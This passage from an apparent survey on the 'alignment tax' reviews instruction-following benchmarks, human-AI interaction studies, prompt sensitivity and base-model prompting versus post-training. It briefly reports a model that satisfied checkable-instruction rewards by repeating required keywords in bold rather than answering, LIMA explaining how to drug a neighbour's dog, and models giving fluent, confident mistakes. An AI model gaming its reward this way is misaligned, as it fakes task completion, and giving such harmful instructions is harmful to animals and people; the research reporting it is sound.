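The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, on which Olmo 3 improved during reinforcement learning. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, and prompt-level scoring passes a response only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 obeyed 83.6% of the individual instructions but passed only 76.9% of the prompts.

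Strict scoring can fail a response for a trivial reason. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. So Zhou and colleagues also offer a loose score, which accepts a response if it passes with any combination of formatting marks, the first line and the last line removed. This can pass responses that should fail, because cutting a line may bring an overlong answer under its limit.

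A response can also pass by luck. *DIAL* (2026) reports that five models passed about 10% of IFEval's prompts when the instruction was left out, so a base model that scored 10% might not be following instructions at all.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers were training models too closely for the IFEval benchmark, so they built a harder successor, IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although Olmo 3.1 later did better.

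They compared stages of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and then added reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version, then trained on checkable instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
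| The same, with a preference model added to the reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The table starts after SFT because Pyatkin and colleagues marked the scores of base models before any post-training as not available. Base models have no chat template, the standard layout that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The figures therefore don't measure T between a base model and its post-trained version. Preference training after SFT raised scores by more than eight points on IFEval and about five on IFBench.

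The fourth row shows why a high score may not mean a more useful model. Training only on checkable instructions raised both instruction scores but lowered the AI judge's preference by 12 points. One model trained this way answered a word problem about the price of flowers by repeating the required keywords in bold. The researchers then added a bonus for responses that obeyed the instruction if a preference model scored them well, and a penalty if it scored them badly. This recovered most of the lost preference but gave up much of the gain on IFBench.

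The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model is an even clearer case. After training on checkable instructions alone, it scored 87.8 on IFEval, compared with 74.7 for its developer's instruction-tuned version. But it scored only 15.3 on grade-school mathematics and 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so few people would want it as an assistant.

### Five tasks with a base model and a tuned one

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava et al., 2022), usually known as HALIE after its framework, studied people using four models on five tasks. The models were the base GPT-3 (Davinci), its instruction-tuned version (TextDavinci), a much smaller tuned model (TextBabbage), and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

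Crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, filled in crosswords, chatted about everyday situations, corrected summaries and wrote metaphorical sentences. The model received only what the user typed for the questions and crosswords, but the system added worked examples to the prompt for the other three tasks, a difference that matters for the alignment tax.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Measure | Davinci (base) | TextDavinci (tuned) |
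|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | None | Correct answers | 48% | 69% |
| Crosswords | None | Correct letters | 55% | 63% |
| Conversation | A few conversations | Willingness to chat again, out of 5 | 3.80 | 4.09 |
| Summaries | One at first, then the user's own corrected summaries | Size of the user's edits, in words | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Metaphors | Three | Minutes per sentence | 0.60 | 0.74 |

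If P is the score people reach with a model's help, the alignment tax T was −21 points on the multiple-choice questions, so people did better with the tuned model than with Davinci. This is a large negative tax, and this score is a more useful measure than a preference score. Users of the tuned model also needed fewer queries, 1.8 per question compared with 2.7 for Davinci.

Post-training spared TextDavinci's users some of the trial and error of prompting, which probably explains much of the difference. Davinci's users had to discover for themselves that a base model continues text. One reported better results from typing "cancer is caused by" than from asking what causes cancer. Another learned to ask for a word's "thesaurus" instead of its "synonym".

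The tuned model had a smaller lead, or none, when the system supplied examples. When writing metaphors, users accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions and 51% of TextDavinci's. Outside judges also rated the sentences written with Davinci more highly, 88% to 78%, though that difference could be due to chance. A few-shot prompt likewise narrowed GPT-3's gap with InstructGPT. Lee and colleagues' evidence is only suggestive, because their tasks differed in many other ways and they didn't try the same task with and without examples.

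Tuning also had drawbacks in conversation. Users judged 92% of Davinci's replies to be specific to what they had said, compared with 83% of TextDavinci's. In a sample of five replies from each model to "I have a cat", all five of TextDavinci's included a question about the cat's name. Davinci's were more varied, but one of them was "This sentence is false." Users said about 9% of each model's replies made them not want to talk to it again.

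### When the better model helps less

In a few cases, the model that did best alone was not the best with a user. TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy of the four models on nutrition questions when it answered alone, yet its users tied for the highest. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo did worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may have been looking up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer. There were only six questions per subject, so these reversals could easily be due to chance.

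The summaries suggest a better-supported explanation, that some outputs are easier to correct than others. Outside judges found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage did this largely by copying long passages. But its users made the largest edits, which a judge who sees only the first draft would miss. Their edits also grew over a session, while TextDavinci's users had less to fix as the model picked up their preferences from earlier corrections.

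Misplaced trust is a more serious problem. Crossword players rated TextBabbage more helpful than Davinci, 2.27 to 1.92 out of 5, but filled in fewer correct letters with it, 47% compared with 55%. On one *New York Times* puzzle, people did worse with both tuned models, even though they found TextDavinci more helpful. The researchers suspected that the cause was fluent, confident mistakes, such as an answer from TextBabbage that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

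Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, isolated the effect of trusting bad advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and they could always decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments don't measure whether AI advice hurts on average, because the researchers deliberately chose questions the AI got wrong, but they show how a model that people find easy to use could make them worse off when it is wrong.

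### Programmers with autocomplete and chat

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured working time as well as opinion in *The RealHumanEval*. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had either autocomplete, which suggested the next piece of code, or a chat window. The models couldn't see the task description unless the programmer typed it in.

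Autocomplete came from Code Llama base models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters and from a version of GPT-3.5. The chat window used the chat versions of the same models, and the team later added a group with GPT-4o. These are the results with autocomplete and chat combined:

| Model | Change in time per task, compared with 400 seconds without AI |
|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | +10 seconds |
| Code Llama 34B | −64 seconds |
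| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds |

Only the GPT-3.5 result was clearly distinguishable from chance, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks that people completed. People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but its users were only about 8% faster, and the margin of error included no improvement. Post-training may likewise raise benchmark scores by much more than it speeds up users' work.

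Users' preferences were an even worse guide to how quickly they worked. Programmers accepted 5% of the autocomplete suggestions from Code Llama 34B and 9% of those from the 7B model, although the larger model's users worked faster. More of the larger model's accepted suggestions were still in the code a minute later. Users complained that Code Llama 34B's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow, taking about ten seconds compared with five for the other models.

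The comparison most relevant to the alignment tax is between autocomplete and chat. People rated chat as significantly more helpful, but they performed fairly similarly with both when the underlying model was the same. The experiment changed the interface along with the model, so it can't separate the effect of chat training from that of the interface. GPT-3.5's autocomplete version was also an "instruct" model, so the two Code Llama models are the only clear base models in the study.

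Users complained about both interfaces. Base models don't reliably stop at a suitable point, so Mozannar and colleagues had to cut suggestions off at a random length, and programmers disliked the resulting code fragments. Chat users asked for less explanation and more code.

### What the model knows and what the user obtains

Recent controlled studies usually compare people using a chat model with people using other sources, and seldom include a base model. They can measure usability, meaning how much of a post-trained model's ability people manage to use, but they provide only indirect evidence about the alignment tax.

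In medicine, chat models have helped users surprisingly little. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home.

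When the models were given the full description without a user, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right next step, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time, and people using them did no better than the control group.

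In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so part of the loss in performance came before users had good advice to follow. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. Users also left many correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than the models at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

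Medical exam questions and simulated patients are common substitutes for testing with people, but neither predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions that matched tasks on which their users scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model also did better than real people.

Chat models can still help users despite the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks. But the models alone often beat the novices using them.

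Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Developers could train a model to ask such questions or build them into the system around it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach with 802 US adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. One group used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The others used an agent, built on the same model, that gathered background information and helped them list questions for the doctor. People benefited more from the agent, even though its model had no further training.

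## Whether post-trained models depend less on how a question is worded

People phrase the same request in many ways, and few try several wordings to find the best one. If a model's performance depends heavily on wording, a problem called prompt sensitivity, the model will often do worse for its users than its benchmark scores suggest. Post-training that reduces this sensitivity makes a model more useful even if it teaches the model nothing new.

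### Two measures of steadiness

Here is one question in four versions:

- Question: Which planet is largest? (A) Mars (B) Jupiter. Answer:
- QUESTION - Which planet is largest? [1] Mars [2] Jupiter. ANSWER -
- Which planet is largest, Mars or Jupiter?
- Of Mars and Jupiter, which is the bigger planet?

The first two versions differ only in formatting, and the last two are paraphrases. Someone who knows the answer would get all four right.

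One measure of sensitivity is the spread. Researchers run a whole test in several formats and subtract the worst accuracy from the best:

spread = max A_i − min A_i

where A_i is the accuracy with format i. The other measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs of wordings for which the model gives the same answer. If a model answers "Jupiter" to three of the versions above and "Mars" to the fourth, three of the six pairs match, so the rate is 50%.

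The two measures can give different results. A model that scores 70% with every wording has a spread of zero, but its agreement is imperfect if it gets different questions wrong each time. Neither measure guarantees accuracy, since a model that always answers "Mars" has zero spread and perfect agreement.

### Changes in formatting

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept each prompt's wording fixed and varied only its formatting, such as punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. It tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, GPT-3.5, Falcon-7B and the tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct on 53 classification tasks. The median spread in accuracy across ten formats was 7.5 points, even though every prompt included one or five worked examples. The spread was far larger on some tasks, up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B and,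 in a wider search of 320 formats, up to 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B.

The two Falcon models were the study's only pair of a base model and its tuned version. Both had substantial spreads, so tuning did not remove the sensitivity, though it may have reduced it. When one of two formats worked better for the base model, it also worked better for the tuned model only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A format that suits one model may therefore put the other at a disadvantage.

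Formatting can change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the other model won by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. A two-point alignment tax measured with a single format could therefore turn out to be a gain in another.

### Tuned models and their own bases

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) applied both measures to LLaMA-7B and ten versions of it, each tuned on a different set of instructions. On MMLU, the base model had a spread of 1.6 points across three wordings, and the tuned versions had spreads of 0.2 to 1.1 points. They also asked the models to complete facts, such as where someone was born. The base model's answers to paraphrases agreed 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% to 84.8% for the tuned versions. Six of the ten tuned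 versions improved by more than the 1.4 points the researchers treated as meaningful. The researchers used different prompts for the base and tuned models, chosen to suit each, which may account for some of the difference.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared four base models with their tuned versions using an index that needs no answer key. Suppose that x_1 to x_N are different wordings of one request, and that y_j is the model's response to x_j, with a length of L_j tokens. The index for that request is

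ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) · | log [ P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) ] |

Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when the request is worded differently. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 with the wording that produced it and 0.4 with the other, the term is log 2, or about 0.69. Averaging ψ over many requests gives the Prompt Sensitivity Index, or POSIX. A score of zero would mean that the wording made no difference.

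These are the scores before and after tuning, without worked examples:

| Model | MMLU, new formats | MMLU, paraphrases | Open-ended requests, new formats | Open-ended requests, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
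| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned models were mostly less sensitive to changes in format and more sensitive to changes in wording, especially on open-ended requests. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) also reports that, by this index, ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive than their base models.

The paraphrase results may overstate how much post-trained models depend on wording. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer responses, so a tuned model might answer two paraphrases equally well in slightly different words, yet assign each answer a low probability under the other paraphrase. POSIX would count this as sensitivity, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

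Tuned models did better in a larger comparison, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Qin and colleagues estimated how much each combination of words in a question pushes a model towards or away from the correct answer, and how much those effects change with the prompt. Among 50 open models, the effects changed less in almost every tuned model than in its own base model. The pattern also held for open-ended requests with paraphrased instructions, where POSIX had given the opposite result. Qin and colleagues' index measures relative changes, so it would not rise if all the effects grew by the same factor, which may explain part of the disagreement.

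A single worked example can reduce a base model's sensitivity to format more than tuning does. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests on MMLU, one example reduced Llama 2 7B's sensitivity from 1.12 to 0.51, whereas the tuned version without an example scored 0.81. The few-shot prompt given to GPT-3 may have helped in a similar way.

Training that has little to do with alignment can also make a model less sensitive to how a question is worded. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on FLAN, which has many multiple-choice questions in varied formats, its sensitivity score for new formats on MMLU fell to 0.23. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model saw only one instruction in training, but the variation in performance across other wordings fell by 54% to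 71% in the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models. The 8-billion-parameter model, whose performance varied much less to begin with, showed no clear change.

### Unfamiliar instructions

A tuned model may be steady only with wordings like those it saw in training. To test this, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests. They compared accuracy with these instructions and with ones from the models' training data:

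| Tuned model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |

The largest Flan-T5 did better, on average, with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with correct but unfamiliar ones. On MMLU alone, unfamiliar instructions lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, probably because the ones students wrote for it closely resembled those in the training data. Across versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the drop caused by unfamiliar instructions did not shrink consistently as the models grew.

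Sun and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so their results don't show whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive to wording. The results do show that a study could overestimate an alignment bonus by testing a tuned model with instructions from the model's training data, since the score may be two to six points higher than users would get with their own wordings.

### Correct answers that the scoring misses

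Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. A scoring program may look for a particular letter or phrase and reject a correct answer given in another form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven post-trained models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. It scored the answers with rigid methods like this where available, and again with an AI judge that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

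With rigid scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, this fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly steady results.

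However, some real sensitivity to wording remained. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay nearly constant despite such changes, because the questions a model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

Sclar and colleagues found a case where the scoring method changed which prompt format did better. In a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the researchers counted whichever option the model rated most probable as its answer. When they scored the text the model wrote instead, accuracy was 61% with the colons and 33% without them.

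Rigid scoring could well exaggerate a base model's sensitivity more than a tuned model's, since base models less reliably answer in the expected form. Hua and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they could not check this. The right scoring method also depends on how the answer will be used, because a person can find the correct option in a paragraph, but software that expects a single letter may fail.

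### A higher average or a higher best score

Steadiness affects the alignment tax because T can differ between the average wording and the best one. In this invented example, a base model and two tuned models take the same test with four prompts:

| Model (invented figures) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
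| Tuned, steadier | 76% | 78% | 80% | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Tuned, better throughout | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The steadier model has a T of −28 on the average prompt and zero on the best one. A user who picks a prompt at random therefore gains 28 points on average from switching to it, while an expert who already used prompt 4 with the base model gains nothing. The model that is better on every prompt has a T of −10 on both measures, although its scores still vary by 60 points across prompts.

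If G is the gap between a model's best score and its average, then

T_average = T_best − (G_base − G_tuned)

For the steadier model, this gives 0 − (30 − 2) = −28. The whole bonus comes from a smaller penalty for choosing an ordinary prompt. Tuning could also narrow the gap by making the best prompt work less well, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

Real tuning probably does some of both. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) says, in a review of earlier work, that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the prompt sensitivity in place. It cites a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a tuned model.

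To measure T fairly on the best prompt, researchers should run a similar prompt search for both models and then score the best prompts on new questions. A prompt's top score on a small test may be partly luck, and luck can inflate the best score more when a model's results vary widely.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The best models now answer simple questions very accurately but still have trouble being right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 post-trained models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

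The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the n answers to a question are correct, the chance that k answers picked at random from them are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 6 and k = 4, one wrong answer out of six cuts a question's score from 100% to 33%. Multiplying the scores for the four questions gives the score for the family.

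The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score, where GPT-6.2 Astra was highest at 92.4%. The stricter scores were this high because mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, some of which a model never got right. If mistakes were spread evenly and at random, a model that was right about 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time.

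Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four variants. This could reflect prompt sensitivity or differences between the variants, which aren't pure paraphrases. Some have different correct answers, and some were harder. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the 86% figure is not an estimate of everyday reliability. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure.

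More reasoning made the models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the highest effort. At both settings, the model got at least one of the 16 tries right in nearly every family.

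## How far prompts and a few examples take a base model

In several of the comparisons so far, a few worked examples removed much of the base model's disadvantage. Anthropic's base code model did slightly better with a good prompt than its RLHF version. If a prompt can provide most of the improvement that post-training does, a large negative alignment tax mostly shows that the base model was poorly prompted.

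*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, a base model can already write in many styles, and tuning gets it to use the one users want. If so, a fairly small number of good examples should be enough to align the model.

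### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without a preference model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

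Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%. These models also had different pretraining from LIMA, which may explain some of the results. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because the team built it from the same LLaMA model, using 52,000 examples, and workers preferred LIMA's responses to Alpaca's.

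Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. When the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed level. But adding 30 sample conversations raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%, and cut its failures from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Zhou and colleagues argued that the model must have learned this ability in pretraining to improve so quickly. That is plausible for conversation, which is common in pretraining text.

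LIMA was less reliable on harmful requests. Its training set included 13 full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA named a drug and explained how to give it. Another weakness, common to most preference studies, is that none of the main results came from a test with an answer key.

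### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by checking which words tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose.

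The token that Llama 2 7B's chat version chose was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these set the tone or structure of the response, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. In a response about the Chihuahua, the base model would have chosen the same breed name and size figures. The two models differed most at the start of a response.

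These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. The base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written, so it never had to begin a good answer or recover from its own mistakes. Also, at 7.8%, a 200-token response contains about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose. A single one can determine whether a model answers or refuses, or make a calculation wrong.

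### Three examples in a prompt

Since the models differed most in their opening words, Lin and colleagues tried to supply the right opening with a fixed prompt called URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three requests with answers. One answer lists types of renewable energy, another advises a detective on questioning a suspect, and the third declines to suggest ways to torture a friend who stole money. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, far shorter than the 14 conversations Anthropic used in 2021.

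GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. These are the averages of the six scores, out of 5:

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
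| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For Llama 2 70B, the alignment tax T is −1.34 when the base model uses a plain template and +0.07 when it uses URIAL, a thousand-token prompt. The tuned model therefore scores much better than the base model with a plain template, but slightly worse than the base model with URIAL. When people compared 100 pairs of responses for each of the two stronger models, they rated more than 70% of the pairs as ties and otherwise preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned version.

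The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary, plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18, and its responses averaged 87 words instead of 200. Some of URIAL's success may therefore reflect judges' preference for long, well-organised answers. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weak at mathematics and programming, and suggested that these tasks may still need tuning.

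### Newer models and second questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, an AI judge scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
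|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Base models prompted with URIAL beat their tuned versions on first answers only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With every newer model, the tuned version scored higher. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the prompted base model's first-answer score hardly changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.6 points. Either post-training had improved or newer base models have more ability that this prompt can't bring out. Either way, results from 2023 understate what post-training adds to later models.

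The follow-up scores overstate the problem, because all three of URIAL's examples stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its tuned version's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text, always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With settings like these, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did well with all the settings Zhao and colleagues tried, so its users don't need to search for good ones.

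First-answer scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30, even when the prompt had room for many more. Searching for the most useful examples to add worked better. Adding three chosen this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. But the search chose examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent.

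The examples seem to convey mainly how an answer should look. Removing URIAL's three questions and leaving only the answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by just 0.12 points. However, when the researchers paired each of six example questions with another question's answer, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with tuning more directly by putting examples from one dataset in the prompt and also fine-tuning on them. On first answers, the two methods were about equal for Mistral with up to 50 examples, and prompting was better for Llama with 3 to 30. Fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples rose to 4,000, and it was clearly better on follow-up questions, although none of its examples contained one. For a single answer, a few examples in a prompt can replace light tuning, but they don't match a developer's full post-training.

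### Facts that base models recall better

On some tasks a well-prompted base model still outperforms its tuned version. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry in a competition to answer factual queries, such as where a person died or which countries border another, without looking anything up. They gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B a pattern to continue, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished line about another lake. They sampled at least 64 answers to each query and kept those that recurred. The base model scored 0.684 out of 1 and the tuned version 0.568 (T = +0.116), although the tuned version also had worked examples and a detailed prompt.

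In a separate test on 100 questions about area, the base model got 88% right. The tuned model got 59% in its chat format and 58% when prompted like the base model, so the chat format was not the cause. With 8 to 12 tries per question, the base model produced the correct answer at least once for 95% of questions, and the tuned model for 69%. Khalil and Mourad concluded that the tuned model had forgotten facts. But it may still hold them and rarely produce them, which a dozen tries can't rule out. The loss also depends on the tuning, since Gemma 2 27B lost only eight points on the same test.

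*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports an even larger loss in mathematics. Without worked examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 33 points below its base model on GSM8K. However, each model had 20 tries, and only the base models used a method that makes each try start with a different likely token. The extra variety could explain much of the gap. The paper's medical calculation results also appear to contain a copying mistake, because the base versions of two unrelated 3-billion-parameter models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

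### More examples, better mathematics

LIMA and URIAL did well on open-ended requests, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Scores kept rising roughly as a power law,

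P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the examples would raise the score by about 15%. The rise has to stop somewhere, because no score can exceed 100%, but it hadn't stopped within the range they tested.

They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Zhou and colleagues relied on a similar preference test, which would have favored the less accurate model here.

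Mistakes in format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling as more were added, which helps explain the gap. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

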